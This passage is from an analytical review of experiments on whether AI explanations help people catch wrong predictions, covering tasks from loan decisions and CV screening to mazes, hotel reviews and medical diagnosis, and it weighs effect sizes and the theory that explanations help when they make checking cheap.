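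The third task in the experiment by Liu and colleagues shows how much people's ability to catch wrong predictions depends on what they can check. Workers read short online biographies and decided whether the writer was a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor. The text often contains the answer, and participants in the pilot study looked for words such as "phd" or "surgery". One said that the biographies had "more background on what they did in their lives", while others felt that the defendants' profiles left out crucial information. In the biography task, people agreed with correct predictions nearly 20 percentage points more often than with wrong ones. On familiar cases, those who saw predictions and explanations during the test were clearly more accurate than those who did not. The experiment had no group that saw only predictions, so its results can't show how much of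 that improvement came from the explanations.

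## Experiments on income, house prices, loans and hiring

Rearrest may be too unpredictable for explanations to help, so this section looks at decisions where people have more useful information. In two such tasks, Alufaisan and colleagues' census-income task and Green and Chen's loan task, explanations did not make people significantly more accurate than predictions alone. Five other studies cover similar decisions about people and money, and most recorded separately how people treated correct and wrong advice.

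### Income: how sure the model is, and why

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) compared showing people a model's confidence in a prediction with showing them an explanation of it. Workers on Mechanical Turk read eight facts about each of 40 people from the 1994 US census and judged whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. For each person, they answered first, then saw the model's prediction and chose between their own answer and the model's. One group also saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. Another saw SHAP bars showing which facts pointed to a high income and which pointed to a low one.

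The researchers included as many cases where the model was near 50% confident as cases where it was near 100% confident. This lowered the model's accuracy from 84% to 75% and gave people more errors to catch. People's first answers were right 63% to 65% of the time.

When the model was more than 80% confident, people who saw its confidence score switched to its answer more often than people who saw only the prediction. When it was less confident, the score made little difference. People who saw the bars switched about equally often at every confidence level, as did people who saw only the prediction.

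People could also have used the bars to judge how confident the model was, because orange and blue nearly balance when it is unsure. Zhang and colleagues suspect that people instead looked at whether the longest bar made sense. In two low-confidence examples they give, marital status was the main reason for predicting a high income. That reason is sensible but also common in confident predictions, so it doesn't help much in judging whether a particular prediction is right.

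Neither the score nor the bars raised accuracy. People were less accurate than the model at every confidence level. Because there were only two possible answers, the model was right in most disagreements at every level. The score correctly showed people when the model's predictions were less certain, but even then their own answers were wrong more often than the model's.

Only nine people saw the bars, and the two comparison groups also had nine each. Over 40 cases, a person's score varies by about seven percentage points through luck alone, so a study with groups this small can reliably detect only accuracy differences of about ten points or more. The study is reasonable evidence that confidence scores and feature attributions affect people differently (p < 0.001 for switching), but it provides very little evidence about accuracy.

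An earlier round with 72 people touches on what happens when people have information the model lacks, which the recidivism experiments left open. For half of them, the model did not use marital status, and the screen marked it as extra information. These participants rejected the model's answers about as often as the others did and were not significantly more accurate. However, leaving out marital status lowered the model's accuracy by only one point, so the extra fact was of little use. Nobody in this round saw explanations.

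### House prices: a flaw in plain sight

People are more likely to catch an error if it is large and they know something about the subject. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four preregistered experiments in which a total of 3,800 Mechanical Turk workers estimated, with a model's help, what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for. The simpler of two models added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, then subtracted $260,000. Some participants saw this calculation, while others saw only the result. The other model used eight facts about each apartment, but the researchers chose apartments so that both models gave the same rounded price for all but one. Differences between the groups therefore came almost entirely from what participants were shown.

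The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. For an invented apartment of 726 square feet with one bedroom and three bathrooms, it gives:

3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

A real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms sold for $649,000, but the formula predicted $1.19 million. The error comes from the formula's price per bathroom, so showing people that price is about as favourable a test of an explanation as possible.

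The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups, one of which had no model. People who saw how the simpler model worked were best at guessing what it would predict, so they had understood it. On ordinary apartments, they followed it no more closely than other people followed the eight-fact model without seeing how it worked. Having a model improved people's price estimates for these apartments, but they would have done better by copying its predictions.

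On the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw the workings of either model stayed closer to the inflated price than people who did not see them (p = 0.003). A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices typical of the United States, had the same result (p < 0.001). On the real two-bathroom apartment, people with no model came closest to the true price and people who saw a model's workings were furthest from it. But model users who saw the workings did not differ significantly from those who didn't in how far they departed from the model's estimate.

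Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers on the screen overloaded people and distracted them from the apartment. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they knew there would be a model, and then revised their estimates. Seeing the model's workings no longer made them worse at correcting large errors. In the fourth, some of the 800 people saw a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, seeing the workings again made people correct the model less. With it, the difference disappeared for one unusual apartment (p = 0.996) and was not significant for the other (p = 0.10).

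At least two other explanations are possible. People might have followed the model because seeing its workings made them trust it more. In the first experiment, people who saw the simple formula said they were slightly more confident in its predictions than people who saw the eight-fact model without its workings. In the second experiment they did not report more confidence, but the effect on large errors persisted. People might also have anchored on their own guesses of what the model would predict, which were higher if they knew the formula. But the fourth experiment left out the guessing step, and the effect remained.

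This makes overload the most plausible explanation, but it hasn't been established. Nobody measured what participants looked at. The red message also included a request to take the unusual layout into account, which might have led people to lower their estimates whether or not they had been distracted.

The warning also depended on someone knowing that the apartment was unusual. In their experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues knew because they had designed the apartments themselves, using the formula's high price per bathroom. They suggest training a second model to detect such cases. The visible formula therefore helped experts find the model's errors by searching for weak points in advance, rather than helping people who were pricing one apartment at a time.

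### Loans: two effects that cancel

*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) studied explanations that show the profit or loss the model predicts for each option, which lenders might find more useful than a list of factors. The study recruited 121 people on Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. Each person decided whether to lend to each of 12 applicants, using data from the lending company Lending Club. The AI's recommendation was right for eight applicants and wrong for four. All three groups saw the recommendation, so nobody decided without the AI's help. One group saw no explanation, another saw the predicted profit or loss, and the third saw how important each fact was to the model overall.

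| | No explanation | Importance of each fact | Expected profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed correct recommendations | 79.8% | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| Overrode wrong recommendations | 38.0% | 37.5% | 29.1% |
| Accuracy | 65.9% | 66.9% | 65.5% |

The group with expected profits and losses overrode 29.1% of wrong recommendations, compared with 38.0% among people who saw no explanation. The average across all three groups was 35.1%, but this is a less suitable comparison because it includes the group with expected profits and losses. The first two figures in the top row can be calculated from the other numbers.

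Accuracy hardly changed because two effects nearly cancelled out. Two-thirds of the recommendations were correct, and people followed these four percentage points more often, which raised accuracy by about 2.6 points. They overrode the wrong third nine points less often, which lowered it by 3.0 points. In 1,200 loan decisions with the same share of errors, people would accept about 32 more correct recommendations and fail to override about 36 more wrong ones.

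Most of the change came from recommendations to refuse a loan. When the screen showed an expected loss, people followed the AI 80.6% of the time, compared with 70.7% without an explanation. Showing an expected profit made little difference. Jakubik and colleagues had predicted this from prospect theory, which holds that losses affect people more than equal gains. The expected loss comes from the same model as the recommendation, so if the model has misjudged the applicant, both are likely to be wrong. The figure therefore gives people another reason to comply without giving them an independent check.

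This was a pilot study, and the differences could be due to chance (p = 0.14 for overriding wrong recommendations). With about 40 people per group and this much variation between individuals, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 15 percentage points or more in override rates. The correct answers also depended partly on estimated returns, which Jakubik and colleagues used because nobody can observe what a lender would have earned from the option not taken.

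### Biographies: suspicion without better aim

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 600 people on Prolific to read 14 biographies and decide whether each described a professor or a teacher. The task resembled that of Liu, Lai and Tan, but this study added a prediction-only group and had no unaided group. Everyone saw the same AI recommendations, eight correct and six wrong. One group saw only the recommendations. A second also saw highlights on words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "research", and a third saw highlights on words associated with gender, such as "she" and "husband".

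Participants were right 59.5% of the time without highlights, 56.9% with job-related highlights and 58.0% with gendered ones, differences that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). The AI alone was right 57.1% of the time, so no group did much better than it would have by always following the AI.

People who saw gendered words highlighted overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often than people who saw job-related words highlighted, according to *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga's summary published by the University of Texas. Compared with no highlights, highlighting gendered words led people to reject significantly more of the correct recommendations (p = 0.012). Highlighting job-related words led people to reject fewer of the wrong ones, but the evidence for this is weak (p = 0.097). Neither kind of highlight improved the ratio of good overrides to bad ones.

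The choice of biographies explains why. The AI labelled six of the women as teachers and was right about three. Suppose a reader sees "she" highlighted and decides that gender is a bad basis for guessing someone's job. This objection applies equally to all six recommendations, so each extra one the reader rejects is as likely to be correct as wrong. The number of overrides goes up and accuracy stays the same.

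The problem can remain even when a suspicious explanation does signal a less reliable prediction. With two possible answers, rejecting a set of predictions improves accuracy only if more than half of them are wrong. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time overall but only 60% of the time when it relies on gendered words. A reader who sees "she" highlighted and has nothing else to go on should still follow the model. To do better, the reader needs some other way to tell which 40% of these predictions are wrong.

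Participants seem to have responded to whether the AI looked fair. On average, they rated its fairness at 2.5 out of 5 when they saw gendered words and 3.5 when they saw job-related ones. People who gave the lowest ratings overrode 52% of recommendations, compared with 31% for people who gave the highest. Among those who saw gendered words, overrides had about the same mix of corrections and mistakes whatever rating the person gave.

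Overrides like these can still serve a purpose other than accuracy. Without highlights, people mistook professors for teachers 19.3 percentage points more often when the professor was a woman than when the professor was a man. Gendered highlights cut this gap to 9.7 points. An employer might welcome the smaller gap, though it came from people misjudging more of the men as well as fewer of the women.

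Job-related highlights widened the gap, and they also made people more likely to answer "professor", largely regardless of gender. People corrected the AI less often when it had called a male teacher a professor, and they more often changed a female teacher's correct label to "professor". Perhaps highlighting words like "research" or "faculty" makes almost any biography look academic.

### Job applications: an explanation that can contradict the advice

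In *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024) used a task in which people can check the advice. In five experiments, 1,403 participants acted as recruiters looking for a head of quality management at a car company. They checked 16 two-page CVs against a list of criteria, which half of the applicants met. Some participants worked without advice, while others received advice that was right for 12 CVs and wrong for four.

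The researchers wrote the advice themselves and assigned the errors to CVs at random, so the advice was no more likely to be wrong for a difficult CV than for an easy one. This avoids a problem in the recidivism experiments, where people and models tended to make the same mistakes.

The first two experiments compared advice from a colleague with advice from an AI and found little difference. The first had 370 students and the second had 242 human resources employees. Both groups were right about 68% of the time without advice. When the advice was wrong, the students' accuracy fell to 57.6% and the employees' to 55.9%, so the employees' work experience did not appear to make them less vulnerable to wrong advice.

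The other three experiments included explanations, and all their participants were students. In two of them, a heatmap coloured the words in the CV that were supposedly important to the AI's output. The third showed a bar for each criterion, green if the applicant fully met it and red if not.

| | No advice | Advice only | Advice and explanation | Accuracy when advice was wrong (both advice groups) |
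|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap, 60 seconds per CV (328 people) | 70.6% | 73.7% | 74.4% | 61.1% |
| Heatmap, no time limit (143 people) | 72.7% | 72.8% | 73.6% | 62.1% |
| Bars for each criterion (320 people) | 72.0% | 72.6% | 74.3% | 63.0% |

In the first of these experiments, people with advice and heatmaps were significantly more accurate than people without advice, whereas people with advice alone were not. This doesn't show that the heatmaps helped, because the two groups with advice were less than one point apart. The results of Alufaisan and colleagues' income task could be misread in the same way.

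The last column is also the override rate, so people rejected a little over 60% of the wrong advice. People who worked alone would have disagreed with the same advice 71% to 73% of the time. When the advice contradicted their own view, people adopted an estimated 16% to 26% of it if it was correct and 13% to 15% if it was wrong, based on the rough method that Berger and colleagues used for studies that did not collect initial answers. People were poor at telling when the AI was right, although they did not simply obey it.

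Explanations did not reliably help people reject wrong advice. With a heatmap, the odds that people rejected wrong advice were 1.26 times as high as without one in the first experiment and 0.75 times as high in the second. With bars, they were 1.07 times as high. None of these differences is significant. The weighted average of the three odds ratios is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.88 to 1.30. If people reject 63% of wrong advice without an explanation, this interval means they would reject between 60% and 69% with one. A large benefit is unlikely, at least for students, but a gain of a few percentage points is possible.

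The bars' failure is the most surprising, because Cecil and colleagues chose them to make errors visible. If every bar is green and the AI still calls the applicant unsuitable, even a reader who knows nothing about recruitment can see that the advice contradicts the explanation. When the advice was wrong, people who saw the bars were not significantly more likely to be right than people who saw the advice alone, but they were more confident in their answers, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale (p = 0.008).

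## Experiments on tasks where people can check the answer

Most explanations in the experiments so far described how a model reached its prediction. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that such explanations rarely help someone decide a single case. According to the paper, an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer with less effort than solving the problem from scratch.

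The main example is a maze. Suppose an AI predicts that a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. A person who sees only that prediction can either trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the route, the person can check whether it crosses a wall. Many problems in computer science are similar, in that finding a solution may take an enormous search but checking one is quick.

A valid route proves that the maze has a solution, but if the AI's route goes through a wall, the maze may still have one, so the person has to solve it themselves. Fok and Weld illustrate this with an AI that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations let people see every mistake. People still have to correct those mistakes on their own, so someone who is 80% accurate without the AI would reach 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% with it, and someone who is 50% accurate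 would reach 55%.

The same type of explanation can let people check the answer to one question but not another. Highlighting "born in Ulm" in a trusted encyclopedia is enough to confirm where Einstein was born. But highlighting a critic's praise for a film's special effects doesn't establish that the critic liked the film, because the critic may go on to call it terrible. An explanation also doesn't have to show how the model actually reached its answer. A route that a program draws afterwards is just as easy to check, while an accurate list of a model's numerical weights may be no use.

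An explanation can also reveal a flaw in the AI's reasoning without letting the reader verify the answer, for instance when it shows that the AI diagnosed lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld expect this to help only rarely. Some wrong predictions come with plausible explanations, and readers who distrust a flawed explanation will reject some correct predictions. The experiment with highlighted gender words in biographies showed how often people can reject correct predictions for this reason.

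### Whether checking is worth the effort

People may not check an answer even when they can. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues propose in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) that people weigh, not necessarily consciously, the effort and reward of following the AI, checking its answer or doing the task themselves, and tend to choose the option that seems most worth the effort.

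The table uses invented numbers to show what this implies. Unless a row gives other figures, a right answer earns 50 cents, a wrong one earns nothing, and the AI is right 80% of the time. In this example, people who check always notice a wrong answer and then solve the maze correctly. Each cell shows the average reward minus effort, which is also measured in cents.

| | Follow the AI | Check, and solve if it is wrong | Solve alone |
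|---|---|---|---|
| Easy maze (solving costs 2, checking 2) | 40 | 47.6 | 48 |
| Hard maze, route drawn in colour (20, 3) | 40 | 43 | 30 |
| Hard maze, route described in words (20, 10) | 40 | 36 | 30 |
| Hard maze, route in colour, right answer earns 10 cents | 8 | 3 | −10 |
| Hard maze, route in colour, AI right 95% of the time | 47.5 | 46 | 30 |

People have little reason to follow the AI blindly on an easy maze, with or without an explanation. On a hard maze, an explanation makes checking the best choice only if it is easy to read and the reward is large enough. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these three predictions. They did not test the prediction in the last row, which is that people will check less as the AI improves because errors become too rare to be worth looking for.

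Fok and Weld's account is about whether an explanation makes it possible to check the answer, and the cost-benefit account is about whether people will bother to check. Both imply that explanations should fail to help people catch wrong predictions of recidivism, as they did, because people can't check what a defendant will do in two years' time, however hard they try.

### Reviews and law-school questions

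In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that simply following it more often would do little to raise accuracy. Their 1,626 Mechanical Turk participants judged whether beer or book reviews were mostly positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right about 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law school questions.

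Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's prediction and its confidence, and others saw both plus an explanation. Each group had about 100 people. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that most supported the prediction. For the law-school questions, it was a written argument of up to two sentences. Participants learned after each review or question whether they had been right.

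On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, the AI scored 84%, and people who saw the AI's prediction and confidence scored 89%. People who also saw an explanation scored 88%. Based on the variation in individual scores, the 95% interval for the explanation's effect runs from about 2.5 points worse to half a point better. This is good evidence against any sizeable benefit over showing the prediction and confidence alone, though no group saw a prediction without its confidence. On the other two tasks, people with the AI's help also beat both the AI and unaided people, and explanations again made no significant difference.

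On beer reviews and law-school questions, explanations raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. But when the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw explanations were about five points more accurate than people who saw only the AI's prediction and confidence.

Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on book reviews were obvious. Most people working alone correctly judged the reviews that the AI got wrong, so participants may have noticed the mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less. In written comments, 30% of participants in the book task said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for the law-school questions.

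This could explain why people followed the AI less on book reviews, but not why explanations helped, because people who saw only predictions and confidence saw the same obvious mistakes and got the same feedback. The difference could also be due to chance. Each participant saw only eight wrong predictions about books, eight about beer and seven about law-school questions, so a few unusual reviews could produce a five-point difference. The exception is therefore weak evidence that highlights help people catch errors.

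Some participants also saw an explanation for the second most likely answer. In a review, for example, one colour marked words that supported a positive verdict and another marked words that supported a negative one. In an initial study of beer reviews, adding the second explanation reduced the harm when the AI was wrong but also the benefit when it was right. In the main study, overall accuracy was about the same whether people saw one explanation or two (p ≥ 0.40 on every task).

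Bansal and colleagues tried to combine the advantages by showing the second explanation only when the AI was less confident. As intended, people then agreed with the AI less often, but they were not significantly more accurate. In each set, the AI was right about 18 of the 25 reviews it was less certain about, so the predictions people were given more reason to doubt were still usually correct. It made one mistake on the 25 reviews it was more certain about, and nothing on the screen drew attention to that mistake.

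With both kinds of explanation, people had to do the task themselves to check the AI's answer. To verify a verdict on a review, they had to read the review, which took about 17 seconds. The law-school explanations gave them even fewer clues that an answer was wrong. One of the researchers had written the arguments for the AI's wrong answers, matching the tone of the arguments for correct answers and keeping them about as concise. Readers could spot a bad argument only by working through the logic, as they would to solve the question.

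Few participants seem to have used the explanations to check the AI. In the sample of comments Bansal and colleagues analysed, 17 people, about 5% of those who had seen an explanation, said they used explanations to check the AI's reasoning, and 29 said the highlights helped them read faster. People also liked some explanations that did not improve their decisions. When an expert chose the highlights on beer reviews, 70% of participants found the AI useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its prediction and confidence.

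### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues designed a task in which checking an answer could take much less effort than finding it. Participants had to decide which of four exits a maze led to, and a simulated AI suggested one. The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had scored alone in pilot studies. Easy mazes were 10 squares wide, medium ones 25 and hard ones 50. Some participants saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw a coloured route to it, which always went through a wall when the exit was wrong.

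The first experiment had 340 participants and compared the coloured route with the prediction alone. The second replaced the coloured route with written directions such as "left, up, right", which people had to map onto the maze. The third used hard mazes and made the mistakes easier to see. In the fourth, 114 people solved hard mazes for a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents per correct answer.

Vasconcelos and colleagues report estimates from a statistical model. The size of the estimates implies that they are on a log-odds scale, so they can be converted into odds ratios. The table shows how many times higher the odds of following a wrong prediction were in the condition named first.

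| | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Easy mazes: prediction alone against coloured route | 1.2 | 0.2 to 8.8 |
| Medium mazes: prediction alone against coloured route | 2.5 | 0.7 to 8.0 |
| Hard mazes: prediction alone against coloured route | 5.7 | 2.4 to 16 |
| Medium mazes: written directions against coloured route | 5.1 | 1.7 to 16 |
| Hard mazes: written directions against coloured route | 5.1 | 2.0 to 13 |
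| Hard mazes with bonuses: prediction alone against coloured route | 12 | 5.6 to 29 |
| Hard mazes: 1-cent bonus against 50-cent bonus | 2.5 | 1.5 to 4.3 |

An odds ratio of 5.7 means that someone who would follow half of the AI's wrong predictions without the route would follow only about 15% of them with it. The benefit appeared again with new participants in the fourth experiment. In the first experiment, the route also made people more accurate overall on hard mazes. These results are much stronger evidence that an explanation can help people catch errors than any from the experiments on defendants, loans or job applicants.

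Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that the route reduced over-reliance in hard mazes but made no difference in easy ones. Their evidence for no difference in easy mazes is weak. The interval there is wide enough to include the effect they found in hard mazes. People also seldom followed wrong predictions in easy mazes, so the experiment was a poor test of whether the route helped with them.

The comparison with written directions was not randomized. Vasconcelos and colleagues separately recruited the people who saw written directions and compared them with participants from the first experiment. The result still fits the theory well. Written directions contain the same information as a coloured line, but people who saw them followed wrong predictions about as often as people who saw no explanation.

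In the third experiment, 16 new participants saw a route that stopped where it hit a wall. Another 15 saw a route that continued but turned blue after crossing the wall. The blue-route group saw about three wrong predictions each, or roughly 45 in total, and followed none of them, so over-reliance was 0%.

This is the most an explanation could achieve, and no real system is likely to match it. The experimenters' program turned the route blue because the route had crossed a wall. An AI that could detect the crossing should not recommend the exit. Like the red warning about unusual apartments, the blue line shows that people will reject a prediction when something clearly marks it as faulty, but not that they can find the fault themselves.

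The fifth experiment measured how much people valued explanations. Its 76 participants repeatedly chose between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion and earning fewer credits for solving one with an explanation too. The payment for the option with an explanation rose when participants declined that option and fell when they chose it, until the two options seemed about equally attractive. People gave up about 17 more credits for a coloured route on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a coloured route than for written directions. As the cost-benefit account predicts, they were willing to pay for explanations that saved them work.

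Vasconcelos and colleagues had first tried a reading task in two studies. People answered questions about one or five paragraphs from Wikipedia, and the explanation highlighted the AI's answer in the text. The researchers stopped both studies early because they saw no large effect. Highlighting should have made the answers easy to check, but people could also find them quickly by skimming. In one of the studies, at least 7 of the 17 people who had five paragraphs and no explanation said they had skimmed or searched the text. The cost-benefit account can explain why highlighting failed to help much, but the researchers arrived at this interpretation after the studies and then chose a task that suited the account better.

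### Fake hotel reviews

People's accuracy can rise a great deal even when they can't check the answer. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), Mechanical Turk workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and other Mechanical Turk workers had written the fakes. The model, which had learned from word patterns, was 87% accurate. People working alone were right 51.1% of the time, no better than guessing.

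People were right 61.9% of the time when they saw the model's prediction, and 72.5% of the time when a heatmap also marked the ten words in the review that counted most. The heatmap seems to have helped, and the gain of almost 11 points is far larger than any in the experiments on defendants or loans.

People who saw the heatmap followed the model in 78.7% of cases. Someone who followed it equally often, but chose the cases at random, would be right 0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13 = 71.2% of the time. The heatmap group scored 1.3 points more. These figures imply that people followed about 79% of the model's correct predictions and 74% of its wrong ones. Lai and Tan did not find this difference statistically significant.

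The heatmap group caught only about 26% of the model's errors, while someone tossing a coin for each review would have caught about half. The group still scored much higher overall than the 50% expected from coin tosses, because they followed a good model.

Results from other groups in the experiment confirm that people could be persuaded without useful information. People shown a heatmap that marked words at random followed the model in 73.4% of cases, more often than people shown the prediction alone. The real heatmap was significantly more persuasive, so its content had some effect. But people told that the model was 87% accurate reached 74.6% accuracy themselves, slightly more than those shown the real heatmap. Even falsely telling people that the model was only 50% accurate made them follow it more, unless the statement also said that the model would be right 5 times out of 10.

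Readers could check almost nothing in the heatmap. One participant noticed in a training example that fake reviews often used "my" and "I", and tried to match that pattern. But a reader would need to know who wrote a particular review to tell whether such a word showed it was fake. Fok and Weld's account therefore fits both parts of the result: people had no way to spot errors, and they improved by following a model that was far better at the task than they were.

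### How much cheap checking explains

Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the answer. They judged that it did in five cases, and they list all five as showing complementary performance, meaning that people and AI together did better than either alone. Of the other 24 results, 21 did not show complementary performance. The remaining three, including two from Bansal and colleagues, did, but people and AI also achieved it without explanations.

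This clean split is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld knew the results when they classified the explanations. At least two of the five successes are also doubtful. One is a trivia experiment by Feng and Boyd-Graber. Two years before Fok and Weld counted it as a success, they and other colleagues of Bansal had joined him in listing it among the studies without complementary performance, because the AI outplayed top trivia players. Another is the maze study, which had no group that solved the test mazes unaided.

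A fairer test would measure how easily people can check an explanation before anyone knows whether it improves decisions. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) takes a step toward this by proposing a measure of whether a written justification helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. To avoid circularity, researchers would have to measure this in one group of people and use the result to predict how another group performs.

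*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) found that feature-based explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI when decisions were easy but not when they were hard, the reverse of the conclusion from the mazes. The results may differ because the tasks were hard for different reasons. A large maze takes a long time, but anyone can see whether a line crosses a wall. If a decision is hard because people lack knowledge, they may also lack the knowledge to judge the explanation.

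In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, de Jong, Paananen and Tag asked people to find the shortest path through a network and, in a second study, to correct spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, and full explanations reduced it more. Fok and Weld had suggested that for shortest-path problems, showing only the AI's path would not be enough for people and AI together to outperform either alone, because people would also have to know that no other path was shorter. Lower over-reliance is consistent with this, since people can catch more errors and still not beat the AI. But it suggests that explanations can help even when they don't let people fully check the answer.

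An explanation can be quick to read but hard to check. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) showed 162 people answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could consult the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw a language model's argument about the answer. The researchers instructed the model to justify the answer, but it sometimes argued against a wrong one instead. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the groups' accuracy and acceptance rates.

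| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Written argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Accepted correct answers | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Rejected wrong answers | 74% | 81% | 41% |

People given the written argument took the least time and were by far the worst at catching errors. The paragraphs from the source also saved time, but they let people compare the answer with the source text rather than with another AI's opinion. The three groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly (p = 0.08). *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) also distinguishes information that makes an answer easier to verify from information that makes it look more authoritative.

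The recruitment experiments by Cecil and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the theory. Comparing the coloured bars with the AI's advice took about as little effort as following a line through a maze, yet the bars did not significantly help people reject wrong advice. Perhaps people looked at the bars without comparing them with the advice, or could not tell whether the bars or the advice were wrong. People may therefore fail to act on an error even when an explanation makes it visible.

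The effort needed to check an answer therefore accounts for much of the pattern. It accounts for why explanations failed on recidivism and fake reviews but helped on hard mazes, and why a coloured route and the same route in words had different effects. It doesn't account for the recruitment results, and the evidence that easier checking helps comes mostly from puzzles whose explanations were designed to be perfect. Vasconcelos and colleagues also found in pilot studies that small changes, such as adding a progress bar or naming the AI, affected the results.

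Few high-stakes decisions can be checked the way a maze can. Nobody can check at the time of the decision whether a defendant will reoffend or a borrower will repay. Fok and Weld say most medical applications have the same problem, because the usual explanations list the features behind a diagnosis without establishing that it is correct. Higher stakes should make people more willing to check, as the bonuses did, but that doesn't help when they have no way to check. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, an article about the maze research, adds that developers have few techniques that make checking much easier than doing the task by hand.

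People in many of these jobs also have little time. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians had no time to examine feature-based explanations for individual patients and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated. Such evidence can help clinicians decide how much to trust the tool in general, but it can't show which of its predictions are wrong.

People can sometimes still check parts of a high-stakes decision. Lawyers and medical researchers already use AI to extract facts from large collections of documents, and they can quickly check a single fact against a passage from the original. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, the type of support made no significant difference to accuracy on short answers such as a location. On lists and summaries, people with the full article were more accurate than people with the written argument. A judge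 could similarly check the number of prior convictions used in a risk score against the court record. That would catch a wrong input, but it wouldn't help the judge tell whether a forecast based on the right inputs was wrong.

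## Experiments with doctors and medical students

Doctors may be better at spotting wrong predictions than the crowd workers and students in most of the experiments so far, because they know the subject and can often examine the evidence themselves. A radiologist who sees a box drawn around part of a lung knows where to look and can judge whether the patch is pneumonia, although Fok and Weld thought that few explanations in medicine let doctors verify a diagnosis.

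Training alone doesn't protect doctors from wrong advice. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues, 2020) cites 2004 research in which experienced physicians reading mammograms failed to overrule 33% to 48% of a computer's wrong suggestions. In a 2003 study, physicians read electrocardiograms more accurately when the computer's advice was correct, but far less accurately than they did unaided when it was wrong.

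### Correct advice and greater confidence

Some medical experiments can't show whether explanations help doctors catch errors, because all the advice is correct. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), 222 physicians diagnosed patients from chest X-rays, short case histories and correct advice. Some of the X-rays carried a mark showing where the condition was visible. The researchers also varied whether they said the advice came from an AI or a radiologist.

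The marks raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among doctors in internal and emergency medicine (p = 0.042) and by 3.4 points among radiologists (p = 0.12). The study's title attributes the benefit to the non-specialists, but the two gains differ by only 2.3 points. Judging by the reported p-values, the standard error of that difference is about 3.5 points, so the experiment doesn't establish that non-specialists benefit more. On the hardest X-ray, the marks seemed to help the radiologists considerably too.

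The result is good evidence that marking an X-ray helps doctors recognize a real finding. But because the advice was always correct, doctors who accepted everything the AI suggested would have been right every time, and the experiment didn't test what doctors do when the mark is in the wrong place.

Other studies focus more on how doctors feel about the explanations. Chanda and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a system that marks regions of a skin image and describes what it found there in dermatologists' terms. Dermatologists trusted this system more than a conventional AI and were more confident in their diagnoses when using it. An eye-tracking follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), reports that accuracy improved as well. But confidence and trust are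 useful only if they rise more when the AI is right than when it is wrong.

In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave junior and senior clinicians an AI that recommended insulin doses and listed the factors behind each one. The junior clinicians became more confident and chose doses more accurately. The senior clinicians also became more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed.

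The way He and colleagues produced the explanations could make errors harder to catch. After a panel of three specialists reviewed early versions and objected to items that conflicted with medical knowledge, the researchers added penalties to the program that generates the explanations so that it would avoid such items. They did not change the model that recommends the doses. If that model ever picks a dose for a medically absurd reason, the penalties tend to keep that reason out of the explanation, where a doctor would need to see it to catch the error.

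### A biased model and its heatmaps

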